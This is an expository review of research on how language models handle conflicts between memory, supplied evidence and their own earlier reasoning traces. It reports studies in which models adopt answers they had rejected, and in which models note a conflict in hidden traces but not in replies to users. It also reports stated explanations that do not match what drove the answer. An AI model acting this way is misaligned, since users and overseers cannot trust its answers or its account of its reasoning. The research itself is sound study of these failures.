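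In public statements, developers promise access to new information but don't explain how a model should weigh it against memory. CJR quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask" and Anthropic's that its search tool reaches content "beyond its knowledge cutoff". The companies don't disclose exactly how their systems decide when to search. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the Maduro question as "likely fraud", and CJR takes this to mean that the question received less computing effort. *Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with old training data. CJR disagrees, arguing that a chatbot advertised as having live search is defective if it doesn't search when asked a plain question about the news.

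## Noticing a conflict without acting on it

A chatbot that repeats an outdated answer may have misjudged the new evidence, or it may have judged the evidence correctly but failed to act on that judgment. Wallat and colleagues found hints of the second problem in gpt-oss-120b, which often considered whether a fact could change but rarely used the result to reject a false passage.

### Producing, checking and using an answer

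Kawada and Kellis tried to separate these problems by giving each model three tasks based on the same item. In one, the model solved the problem alone. In another, it judged whether a proposed answer was correct. In the third, it had to solve the problem after a user or a tool gave it that same proposed answer. Each task had its own prompt, so the model didn't see its earlier verdict when it answered.

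The clearest results come from logic puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving. A puzzle lists conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Finding them may take many attempts, but checking a proposed solution only means going down the list. Ministral-3B, the weakest solver, solved 2.6% of the puzzles alone but rejected 98% of the faulty solutions it had to check.

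In about three million trials, 12 models used the faulty solutions 93 to 100% of the time. Whether a model had rejected a solution made almost no difference. Ministral-14B had the lowest rate, using 93.1% of all faulty solutions and 93.0% of those it had rejected. The table shows six of the models. The last column gives each model's highest rate in any of the physics and molecular biology tests.

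| Model | Faulty logic solutions rejected when checking | Rejected solutions used anyway | Highest such rate in science tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.0% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Ministral-14B | 99.5% | 93.0% | 70.2% |

The 99.4% comes from a task in which Llama-3.1-70B had to find the part of a DNA sequence that could code for a protein. The science results varied more than the logic results. In the 18 combinations of model and task where the checks were informative, models used between 42% and 99% of the answers they had rejected, and the rate was above 80% in 13 of those combinations.

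### An ignored verdict or a missing one

These figures suggest, but do not establish, that the models knew an answer was wrong and gave it anyway. The models that rejected nearly every faulty solution had room to write out their working. When they had to judge a whole solution in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance.

In the science tests, Kawada and Kellis also let the models write up to 4,096 tokens of working while using a proposed answer. Ten of the twelve models typically wrote 33 or fewer, so they probably never ran the check and had no result to ignore.

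The high rejection rates are also weak evidence that the models could check solutions, because every solution in that version of the logic test was faulty, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored 100%. A test on single conditions gives better evidence because it included both satisfied and violated ones. Eleven models scored between 67% and 100%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 53%, where guessing would give 50%.

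A model that doesn't run a check it could run still fails at control in Nelson and Narens's sense, because control includes deciding what to do next. This should be easier to fix than when a model runs a check and ignores the result, because a user can prompt the model to check first. Pham and Tran's models answered far more questions correctly after writing down what they remembered, which suggests that writing down a judgement can help a model use it. A direct test would have the model check a proposed answer and then solve the problem in the same conversation.

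Results from Gemma-4-31B give some support to this reading. On electrical circuits and DNA sequences, the model adopted wrong answers 93% of the time when it had to reply without writing out any working. When working was allowed, the rate was 45% in the third of trials where it wrote least and 21% in the third where it wrote most. The longer working may have caused the improvement, or the model may have written more when it already doubted the answer.

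### A readable signal with no effect

Another way to separate judgement from control is to look inside the network. As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. If a simple classifier can predict from the activations whether a proposed answer passes some check, the model has computed the relevant information. Researchers can then add a vector to the activations, which is called steering, to test whether changing that information changes the answer.

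Kawada and Kellis studied the last-digit check in arithmetic by comparing models' activations for two kinds of wrong values: those that kept the correct last digit, such as 137 when the answer was 127, and those that changed it, such as 138. A classifier that distinguished the two kinds scored 0.84 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 on Gemma-4-E4B, compared with about 0.47 with shuffled labels. Both models therefore represented the difference, Llama at least as clearly as Gemma.

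Steering gave the opposite ranking. In two sets of problems, pushing Gemma's activations along this direction moved its preference between the proposed and correct answers 4.3 and 7.5 times as far as a push of the same size in a random direction. In Llama, it had slightly less effect than a random push. The strongest steering raised Gemma's acceptance of proposed values from 37% to 53% but hardly changed Llama's answers. Steering at the other layers tested didn't have much effect on Llama either.

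A classifier can find information in a place the model doesn't use, so Llama might still use the last digit through some other part of its activations. But Llama's behavior agrees with the steering result. Among wrong values to which it initially gave equal probability, Llama accepted those with the right last digit no more often than the others, while Gemma accepted them more often. The test covers only the last digit, though, which is a much narrower signal than whether the answer is wrong.

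Models also appear to represent conflicts between passages. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, classifiers used Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations to distinguish conflicting from consistent inputs. They scored above 0.85 for most types of conflict, compared with 0.5 for chance. The signal was usually strongest in the middle and later layers. Yet the model answered only 20 to 28% of questions correctly on the three types of conflict that had a right answer.

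This gap is weaker evidence of a control failure, because noticing that two passages disagree doesn't reveal which is right. The model's bias towards the first passage is harder to explain this way. When passages described different people or things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69% of the measured influence on Llama's summaries, although there were usually about three passages.

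Steering Llama towards more even use of the passages raised its accuracy on conflicts involving dates from 19.5% to 38.7%. So the model could have done better with the same evidence. But the researchers steered along a direction for balancing the use of passages rather than the one that signals a conflict, so the experiment doesn't show whether the conflict signal affects the answer.

### What the user gets to hear

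A model that notices a conflict can also tell the user about it. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, tested whether five recent models do this without being asked. They used only questions that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, so the models knew the facts that the documents contradicted.

In one example, a patient with a stab wound needs fluid drained from around the heart. The false document recommends draining the space around the lungs instead, and cites a trauma manual and a journal article.

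When the models had to choose an answer and briefly justify it, they mentioned the conflict in only about a third of their replies. GPT-5.4 mentioned it far more often than the other four. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning traces than in the justification meant for the user. Many chat applications hide the trace by default, so users may never see that the model noticed a conflict. Claude Sonnet 5 did the reverse, mentioning conflicts in its justifications that did not appear in its traces.

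In all five models, replies that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to give the right answer. Most wrong answers didn't mention it, which Luo and colleagues take to mean that the model never registered the conflict. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a model can detect a conflict without writing about it, and Claude's traces show how incomplete a written record can be. Replies that mentioned the conflict but still adopted the document's answer are clearer failures of control. These were most visible in the Gemini and Qwen models.

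The researchers then put the documents into realistic requests, such as updating an emergency department's protocol for chest injuries. Claude was the most likely to refuse, while GPT-5.4 usually did the task but corrected the false claim more often than the other models. Only these two were more reluctant when asked for an official document than for something like personal notes.

Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible. The same five models also rated the documents' plausibility, so when they rated a false document as plausible, they had probably not detected the error. Their failure to flag it may therefore reflect poor judgement rather than an inability to act on a conflict they had detected. In some cases, though, a model rated a document as fully plausible and then flagged a conflict when it had to act on the document.

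### Reasons and confidence

A model's explanation may not match what determined its answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examined this with 200 PopQA facts, half very popular and half obscure. The study counts eight models, but two are repeat tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning switched off. Each model received a false document, wrote out its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered.

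The models seldom claimed to have known the false answer already. Among the 2,263 replies that adopted a false answer, a detection program flagged claims of independent knowledge at rates ranging from 3.6% for DeepSeek R1 to 15.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. About 40% of those flags were wrong, so Llama's real rate is closer to 9%. In one correctly flagged reply, Llama wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska, though no such village exists.

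These low rates are partly due to the prompts. One prompt told the models to answer only from the document, and it produced about two-thirds of the replies that adopted the false answer. A model following that instruction has little reason to claim it already knew the answer.

Only one of the 2,263 replies concluded in its reasoning that the document was wrong and then gave the document's answer. When a model wrote that the document was wrong, it almost always acted on that conclusion. This fits the idea that the models in the logic tests used faulty solutions because they had not yet checked them.

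Jeripity Venkata is more pessimistic, and concludes that a model's written argument is mostly a display of knowledge that stays the same whatever the model decides. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions. A program that measures similarity of meaning scored the two pieces of reasoning at 0.784 on average, compared with 0.817 when the answers agreed.

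The measure is poorly suited to this question. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before the comparison, and two arguments often differ in those phrases. The remaining text is largely about the same subject. For example, Claude twice described Tsutomu Seki as an astronomer who discovered comets and taught guitar, then accepted the claim that he was a politician in one text and rejected it in the other. The two texts still scored 0.916.

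On obscure facts, confidence ratings correlated only weakly (0.13) with whether the model had known the answer beforehand, accounting for about 2% of the variation. Six of the eight models were also somewhat more likely to follow the document when they gave lower confidence ratings, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.23. In both versions of Claude, this correlation was close to zero.

The document-only prompt is a likelier cause of Claude's result than the reversal proposed in the paper, in which Claude confidently followed documents that it had been told might be wrong. Under the document-only prompt, the models followed the document almost every time, and their confidence ratings reflected trust in it. When Jeripity Venkata left out that prompt and looked only at obscure facts, Claude's correlation was −0.59, even though the prompt that supposedly caused the reversal was still included.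 The same change strengthened GPT-4o's correlation from −0.23 to −0.73.

### Confidence that does control the answer

Evidence from questions without documents is more favourable. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer, then repeated the questions with an extra option to decline.

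GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones much better than a question's difficulty or wording did. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. The other three models also declined more often when their confidence was low.

To test whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence. It declined 28.2% of the questions with no steering, 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering, and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from shifts in confidence, and 26% from a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

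That division is less certain than the overall effect. Kumaran and colleagues built the steering vector by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer over declining with questions where the preference was slight. Their measure of confidence shifts also included the probability of declining, so both the vector and the measure contain some of the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

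The control was also rather crude. Without the option to decline, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. With that option, it declined more than half of them and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, a gain of only about five points. The prompt urged caution and warned that some questions might have no right answer, although every question had one. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

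Declining to answer is also simpler for a model than resolving a conflict, because it only has to compare its confidence with a threshold, without also judging a second source. These results are therefore consistent with the failures with proposed answers, though they rule out the general claim that models have access to their own uncertainty but never act on it.

### Adding the control from outside

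If a model's self-ratings are informative but don't guide its effort, another program can use them to guide it. Cao and colleagues built such a program, which they call a metacognitive harness. The model gives ratings before and after solving a problem, and a rule fitted to 100 separate problems uses them to decide whether to accept the answer or try again, up to four attempts in total. If there are several attempts, another call to the model chooses among them.

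On 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, the harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%. It used an average of 2.4 attempts per problem and raised the cost from 29 to 78 cents. Making four attempts at every problem and having a model combine them gave 53.7% accuracy and cost $1.42. Making extra attempts selectively therefore seems to work better than making them on every problem.

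It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the self-ratings. In a smaller test on 100 problems, the full harness scored 47.0%, and retrying at random with the same average number of attempts scored 45.7%. With so few problems, the full harness's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 57%, so the 1.3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The harness helped most when Claude gave its first answer a low rating, raising accuracy from 16% to 42%. When the rating was high, accuracy fell from 67% to 64%, although a third of those first answers had been wrong. The same weakness would matter when memory conflicts with evidence, because a model that confidently remembers an outdated fact would give its answer a high rating, and the rule would accept it.

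How well the method works also depends on the model. Cao and colleagues tested whether the self-ratings of nine models could separate right answers from wrong ones and whether the ratings matched actual accuracy. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all the tests. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings separated right from wrong answers well but were far from its actual success rate, a mismatch that a fitted rule could largely correct. Gemma 4's ratings before solving were barely better than chance, so they contained too little information for such a rule to help.

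### How the gap varies

The same model may act on its checks in one task but not in another. Gemma-4-E4B used the last-digit check in arithmetic, where steering along that signal changed its answers. But in the logic puzzles, it adopted every faulty solution it had rejected.

Whether a model acts on a conflict seems to depend partly on how easy the answer is to check. In the science tests, correctly rejecting an answer measurably reduced a model's use of it only in the task where checking was easiest, which was verifying a matching DNA strand that the model could check one letter at a time. Models that were better at checking also tended to adopt fewer of the answers they had rejected.

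In arithmetic, even an instant verdict usually had some influence. Kawada and Kellis had nine models judge in one word whether a proposed value was right or wrong, and measured how strongly each model favored one answer over the other. They then compared values that the model had initially considered equally likely. A rational model should give a weight of 1 to a verdict that is well calibrated and adds new information. The actual weights were between 0.23 and 0.57 when the value came from a user, and mostly between 0.08 and 0.50 when it came from a tool.

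For four of the models, giving their instant verdicts little weight was sensible because those verdicts were barely better than guesses. Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts, however, separated right values from wrong ones well. The model gave them some weight against a user's claim but essentially none against a tool's. This is stronger evidence of a control failure than the 100% in the logic puzzles, because the model could make the judgement without any working, and whether it used that judgement depended on who had supplied the number.

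Asking a model afterwards whether it believed its source won't reliably reveal such a failure. In another experiment, Kawada and Kellis showed Llama-3.1-8B wrong values for 60 arithmetic problems. Before answering, it judged 58 of the values to be correct, but it used only 28 in its answers. The researchers then replaced part of its internal state with the state from a run in which it had not used the value. It now used none of the values and, when asked again after answering, called all 60 incorrect, changing its verdict to match its answers.

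## When earlier reasoning contradicts the evidence

A model that writes out its reasoning can describe a conflict accurately and still give the answer it has just identified as wrong. DeepSeek-R1 did this when researchers asked it where to cross the Arctic Circle in Norway and supplied a false passage that put the crossing at Oslo. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the reasoning trace, which gives the circle's latitude as about 66°33' north and Oslo's as about 59°55', flags a possible mistake in the passage, and places the real crossing near the Saltfjellet mountains. The trace then concludes that the question is about the passage, and the model answers "Oslo".

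Given false passages for 100 questions, R1 produced the passage's answer 78% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1's training in reasoning, did so equally often. R1's traces were barely longer with a false passage (219 tokens on average) than with a correct one (199). The reasoning made the conflict visible, but there is no sign that it changed which answer R1 gave.

In other cases the trace itself affects the choice, because the model reads it back while answering. A trace that already contains a conclusion is a third source, alongside memory and the supplied evidence. It is text in the model's input, as evidence is, but it comes from the model and can go out of date, as memory does. Suppose a model works out an answer from a document, and a later search returns a corrected version. The old trace is now stale, meaning that the current evidence contradicts its conclusion. That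 conclusion, like any of the model's earlier answers, adds no new evidence.

### Crossing traces with evidence

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) tests whether a model follows earlier reasoning or the evidence that contradicts it. The test uses questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers copied each question's supporting paragraphs and replaced the right answer with a false one of the same type. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, proposed the replacements and confirmed that the original paragraphs led to the right answer and the edited ones to the false answer. After this check, 683 pairs of original and edited versions remained from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue.

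Each model reasoned over both versions of the evidence, producing two traces. The researchers kept a pair only if each trace stated the answer from its own version and not the answer from the other. They then gave the model the original evidence with the trace from the edited version, or the reverse. The final answer showed whether the model had followed the evidence or the trace.

The researchers gave the models the stored trace in two ways. In continuation, they put the question and the current evidence in the prompt, inserted the trace into the model's own thinking block, closed the block and had the model answer immediately. In a separate call, they switched thinking off and sent a new request with the question, then the trace as ordinary text, then the evidence.

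One HotpotQA example involves the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model, read evidence with an altered birthplace and wrote a reasoning trace that based its conclusion on that evidence. The researchers then restored the original evidence. When the model continued from the trace, it repeated the trace's conclusion, even though its prompt now contained the correct birthplace. Given the same trace and evidence in a separate call, it gave the answer that the evidence supported.

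The table shows the results for three models. "Benefit from trace" is how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the researchers removed a trace that agreed with the evidence.

| Model and question set | Evidence followed, continuation | Evidence followed, separate call | Benefit from trace, continuation | Benefit from trace, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 78.0% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
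| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6% | 74.2% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1% | 60.1% | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 11.8% | 62.1% | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5% | 59.5% | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 40.7% | 14.1 | 9.6 |

The separate call raised evidence-following by 29.9 to 60.6 points. Using a larger model helped much less. On the HotpotQA pairs shared by four sizes of Qwen3, the continuation rate rose from 8.7% with 4 billion parameters to 21.4% with 32 billion.

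The benefit from the trace, by contrast, never differed by more than 4.7 points between the two set-ups. Researchers often delete a trace to measure how much a model relies on it. Here, that test would have shown similar reliance in both set-ups and missed the large difference in how they handle a conflict. With a correct trace that matched the evidence, the separate call was at most 1.9 points less accurate than continuation for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma4-E4B.

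### Which text comes last

The two set-ups differ in the position of the trace, the order of the inputs and the instruction. Li and colleagues isolated the effect of order by moving the evidence ahead of the trace in the separate call. On HotpotQA, evidence-following dropped from 74.2% to 37.8% for Gemma4-E4B and from 60.1% to 28.8% for Qwen3-14B. For these two models, most of the advantage of a separate call came from placing the evidence last. Kawada and Kellis found a similar preference for later messages in arithmetic.

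Order mattered less for gpt-oss-20b, whose rate fell only from 78.0% to 70.8%. Most of that model's gap must come from putting the trace in the thinking block or from the accompanying instruction. The experiment changed those two together, so it can't separate their effects.

When the researchers labelled the trace in the separate call as the model's own earlier reasoning, evidence-following unexpectedly rose by 3 to 8 points. This seems to count against the idea that Claude and GPT-5.5 resisted false sentences because they were committed to their own earlier answers, although the two tests used different models and prompts.

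Irrelevant paragraphs, known as distractors, made the separate call less effective. When the researchers put the original distractors back on MuSiQue, gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence 41.3% of the time instead of 62.1%, and Qwen3-14B did so 25.3% of the time instead of 40.7%. Gemma4-E4B lost only about 7 points and still followed the evidence 52.7% of the time. Search results usually contain such paragraphs, so the rates in the table are probably higher than a working RAG system would achieve.

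### The last line and when it forms

Most of a trace's value is in its final line, which usually contains the conclusion. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, that line alone gave accuracy within 2 points of the full trace. Removing only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points.

In the same study, the researchers also took reasoning traces that had led four Qwen3 models to the right answer and replaced that answer with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Between 40% and 64% of the models' answers then became wrong, even though the full evidence was still in the prompt. Deleting the reasoning step closest to the supporting evidence made only 5% to 16% of answers wrong. When these models answer by continuation, they seem to copy the conclusion far more than they rework the argument.

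If the conclusion has so much influence, it matters how early the model reaches it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut reasoning traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately, to find when its answer last changed. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

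The 32% is an average over very different tasks. With brief reversals filtered out, the answer changed on about 1% of questions about which software tool to use, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 77% of mathematics problems with numeric answers. So early commitment is common when the model can guess an answer at once, but much less common when it has to calculate one. The remaining tokens aren't necessarily wasted, since a model may use them to confirm its answer.

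Datta and colleagues' results suggest that a document often has to arrive early to affect the conclusion. They don't show how firmly a model holds an early answer, because the evidence didn't change during the reasoning. Li and colleagues also found a timing effect when they removed distractors. Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of MuSiQue questions exactly right with distractors present throughout, 39.5% when they were removed only at the answering step, and 47.0% when they were removed before the model wrote its reasoning trace.

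### Checking the trace or reasoning again

An obvious remedy is to tell the model that its reasoning may be outdated. The researchers tried this with Qwen3-14B, instructing it to check each step against the evidence and follow the evidence if the two disagreed. They also tried renewed reasoning, in which the model started a new trace over the current evidence and received the stale trace only as "previous notes" that might be wrong. The table shows the results for the 638 HotpotQA pairs.

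| Procedure | Followed the evidence | Followed the stale trace | Tokens per answer, including the old trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 14.1% | 72.2% | 76.8 |
| Continuation with an instruction to verify | 12.9% | 73.6% | 77.0 |
| Separate call | 60.1% | 34.0% | not reported |
| Renewed reasoning | 86.6% | 4.4% | 145.4 |

Reasoning again brought the model close to the 90.2% that it scored when it first reasoned over the same evidence. This took about twice as many tokens, but both totals are small because the original traces averaged only 68 tokens. A second attempt would take many more tokens for a model that writes thousands per problem.

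The failure of the instruction to verify is limited evidence about verification itself, because the model had nowhere to write out a check. The researchers inserted the finished trace, closed the thinking block and opened the answer field. The token counts are almost identical with and without the instruction, which confirms that the model wrote no check. A fairer comparison would let the model write its check after the old trace and then answer.

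Renewed reasoning let the model reason further, put the evidence after the old notes and included a warning that the notes might be wrong. The separate call also put the evidence last, so order alone can't explain the further 26 points. The extra reasoning, the warning or both must have helped.

A stronger repair is to discard the old trace. Li and colleagues began with traces that models had written from distractors alone, which usually led to wrong answers. They then either placed the right paragraphs beside the bad trace or had the model write a new trace from those paragraphs without seeing the old one. On 1,578 HotpotQA questions that gpt-oss-20b had failed in both set-ups, adding the right paragraphs beside the bad trace corrected 4.1% of answers when the model answered by continuation and 32.4% when it answered in a separate call. Writing a new trace corrected 49.8% and 49.7%, respectively.

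The set-up therefore stopped mattering once the bad trace was gone. Rewriting also worked better than the other repair for every other model tested, although the margin varied. These repairs used paragraphs that human annotators had marked as relevant, which a working system would have to find itself. Some pipelines routinely start over from the evidence, as the next section describes.

### What this implies for reasoning from memory

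The stale traces in these experiments came from another version of the evidence, not purely from memory, so the results don't directly show what happens when a model reasons from an outdated memory and then receives a correct document. The two directions of the crossed test give some indication.

In one direction, the trace contains the invented answer and the evidence contains the original one, so anything the model remembers about the question should support the evidence. In the other direction, the trace contains the original answer and the evidence contains the invented one, so memory and the trace can both contradict the evidence, as they would if the model had reasoned from memory. The table shows how often models followed the evidence on HotpotQA.

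| Model and procedure | Trace states the invented answer | Trace states the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, continuation | 31.7% | 16.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, separate call | 84.4% | 71.7% |
| Gemma4-E4B, continuation | 19.8% | 7.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B, separate call | 81.9% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, continuation | 18.5% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, separate call | 72.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, renewed reasoning | 89.8% | 83.4% |
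| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, separate call | 77.9% | 38.9% |

In every row, the model follows the evidence less often when the trace states the original answer. A stale trace written from memory is therefore probably harder to correct than the averages suggest. Renewed reasoning lost only about 6 points in this harder case, so it remains the most promising of these procedures for correcting such traces.

Memory may not explain the whole difference. Some edited passages may have hinted at the original answer, for example through a translated name that the automatic checks missed. The models also probably didn't remember the answers to most of these questions. With neither evidence nor a trace, Qwen3-14B gave the exact answer to 16.1% of HotpotQA questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 31.0%. But DeepSeek recalled more answers and showed the largest difference between the two directions, as one would expect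 if memory strengthened the trace. A direct test would select facts that the model can recall, have it reason without a document, and only then supply the conflicting evidence.

### Wrong drafts that keep their influence

Renewed reasoning worked well even though the old trace stayed in the prompt as notes, but results on harder problems are less encouraging. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models solve problems from scratch, then again with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt. The models had to verify each provided draft before writing a new solution. The tasks included competition mathematics, science questions and predicting the inputs of computer programs, and the researchers chose problems that strong open models sometimes but not always solved.

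Wrong drafts typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and by more in some smaller models. On 132 difficult science questions, one wrong draft cut gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 47.0% to 16.9% and that of NVIDIA's Nemotron-32B from 66.8% to 49.4%. The tests of GPT-5 and Gemini covered only four sets of 10 to 21 competition problems, where the effect was weak and sometimes absent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on one set and barely changed on another.

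In a puzzle called the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so the researchers measured how similar two solutions were by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. The solutions that models wrote after seeing a wrong draft resembled the draft more than the solutions they wrote from scratch did.

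Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect, and some models still showed it after they had identified the draft as wrong themselves. Without a draft, gpt-oss-20b solved 51.9% of problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solved only 28.5% in the runs where it had correctly identified the draft as wrong. Those runs may have covered a different mix of problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The Nemotron models mostly recovered once they had rejected the draft, and sometimes did better than with no draft.

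This is better evidence of a gap between judgement and control than the logic puzzles in the previous section, because the verdict was in the same run as the new attempt. But the failure is subtler than adopting a rejected answer, since a model can drop the draft's answer and still repeat the kind of mistake that produced it.

These results probably differ from those of Li and colleagues because answers to competition problems are harder to check. Li and colleagues' evidence stated the facts needed for the answer, so a model could correct its notes by reading it. A model that rejects its draft solution to a competition problem still has to find the whole solution. Leaving the earlier draft out of the prompt is therefore safer when the model has to derive the answer.

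The same effect can undermine systems that have a model repeatedly revise its own work. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b declined over successive rounds when each prompt included its previous attempt. Taking the most common answer from independent attempts raised accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the model filtered each draft and kept only the useful steps. This raised gpt-oss-20b's score on the science questions from 16.9% to 43.7%, close to its score without a draft. The recovery was less complete on some other tasks, and the extra calls at least doubled the cost. The second remedy was to fine-tune gpt-oss-20b to start from scratch after finding an error. With a wrong draft present, its score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but it gained only 2 to 7 points on three other competition sets. The fine-tuned model also made less use of correct drafts,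 so part of the improvement came from ignoring drafts in general.

### Long prompts and shorter checks

Unrelated text in a prompt can also reduce the checking that might expose a stale conclusion. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five models on mathematics and science problems presented alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare, after an unrelated conversation, or together with a second problem. The additions shortened reasoning traces by up to 74%. On olympiad mathematics, the Shakespeare extract cut gpt-oss-120b's average trace from 24,180 to 11,876 tokens and its accuracy from 73.8% to 64.0%.

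Most of the shortening came after the model had found its first candidate answer. To test whether the irrelevant text made the model less likely to check its answer, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had Qwen3-32B write the endings again. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens 46% of the time. With no irrelevant text, it did so 21% of the time and wrote "Wait" about twice as often. The traces were identical up to the cut, so the difference must come from the prompt.

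The extra text also raised the model's stated confidence. Rodionov and colleagues asked the model to rate unfinished traces written after the Shakespeare extract. It gave the highest rating to 41% of them with the extract removed and 85% with it present. A system that uses such ratings to decide when to retry could retry less often just because its prompt is longer.

Irrelevant passages made DeepSeek-R1's traces much longer, at 1,311 tokens on average, which seems to contradict this result. But Marjanović and colleagues asked factual questions and supplied passages that should have contained the answers but didn't. The mathematics problems could be solved without the Shakespeare extract, so the models could dismiss it in a sentence. A long search result may have either effect, depending on whether the model treats it as a likely source of the answer.

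Asking gpt-oss-120b for maximum effort lengthened its traces by about 14% both with and without the extract, so the gap remained. In another test, the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of finished traces. This raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy from 67.0% to only 68.3% when the irrelevant text stayed in the prompt, but to 71.8% when they removed it. The model's accuracy on the problems alone was 72.7%.

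None of these problems involved a conflict, so the claim that long prompts would keep models from correcting stale conclusions in this way is an inference. Li and colleagues saw weaker correction with distractors, but that must have another cause, because their models answered without any further reasoning that the distractors could have shortened.

### Evidence that arrives mid-reasoning

Sometimes the evidence changes while the model is thinking, for example when a user corrects a request or a colleague edits the same code. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) simulated this with mathematics and programming problems in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*. They altered a condition in each problem, let the model begin, and inserted a correction after 10 to 90% of its original trace. The model could keep reasoning after the correction, unlike in continuation in the crossed test.

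Accuracy still fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. One common cause was what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model questions the correction and continues with the original problem. In one programming task, the correction changed a range of scores from "0 to y" to "1 to y". The model returned to the original statement, found that the two versions disagreed and went back and forth between them, even though it had been instructed to expect and use updates from the user.

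The doubt was much rarer in gpt-oss-20b than in the other models. It may arise partly because the researchers inserted the correction into the model's own thinking, where a user's words don't normally appear. They then added a few sentences in the model's voice, stating that it had received an update, had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the loss on the two easier mathematics sets and reduced it on the harder mathematics and the programming tasks.

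With this guidance, continuing usually took fewer tokens than starting again. On programming problems, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy hardly depended on when the correction arrived, and it never used more than 110% of the original amount of reasoning. So a restart isn't always necessary if the model has room to revise its work and accepts the new information.

Wu and colleagues used only corrections that were true and necessary. The added sentences state that the update is genuine, so a model could score well by accepting whatever follows them. They might make it accept a false correction just as readily. A test would need to include some false corrections to show whether the sentences improve the model's judgement or just make it more likely to accept any correction.

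## Procedures for rebuilding an answer from evidence

Models corrected far more stale answers when they reasoned afresh from the current evidence than when they were told to check their old reasoning. In those experiments, though, the researchers already knew which answers were stale. A working system needs some way to trigger the new attempt and to tie it to the evidence, so that the model doesn't simply repeat what it remembers. Several procedures are designed to do both through prompts and the order of calls, without changing the model's weights.

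### Answering twice, then quoting

*ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for checking claims that depend on several documents. The model first names anything that the claim only describes, such as "the band that recorded 'Make Them Gold'". It then splits the claim into smaller questions, answers each from the evidence, and combines the answers into a verdict of true or false.

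Memory can replace the evidence whenever the model has to read an answer from a document. At those points, the procedure adds a check:

1. The model answers the question with the evidence in the prompt.
2. It answers the same question in a separate prompt without the evidence.
3. If the two answers match, the system flags the first as possibly remembered.
4. The model answers a flagged question again and quotes the span of evidence that supports its answer.

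A second check covers the reasoning steps. The model receives its own output with an instruction to report any error, and it redoes any step where it finds one.

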